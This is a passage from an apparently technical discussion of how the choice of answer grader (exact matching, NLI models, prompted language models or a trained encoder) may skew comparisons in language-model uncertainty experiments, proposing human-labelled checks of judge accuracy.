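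A similar effect could have favoured exact matching in one substitution experiment and the trained encoder in the other. *Anchor and Check* graded short answers against lists of accepted names. A correct answer in an unusual wording counts as wrong if the list lacks that wording, and exact matching is also more likely to give that question a high entropy. Hoche and colleagues graded answers with language models that compare meaning and allow for extra words. They trained the encoder on labels from one such grader and tested it on labels from another, so both applied much the same standard. Neither study measured how much its choice of grader affected the comparison.

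To separate these causes, researchers would need to ask the same questions twice, once for a short answer and once with no limit on length. They could then cluster both sets of answers with each judge (exact match, an NLI model, a prompted language model and the trained encoder) and have people label which answers are correct and which mean the same. Kuhn et al. and McCabe et al. collected human labels of meaning but didn't measure how the AUROC changes with the judge. The two substitution experiments measured that change, but without human labels for whole clusters.

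Anyone with a working system can run a smaller check on that system's answers. Labelling 300 pairs measures the judge's accuracy to within about 3 points if the judge is right around 93% of the time. The two answers in each pair should be worded differently, since identical strings barely test the judge, and the check should count false splits and false merges separately.
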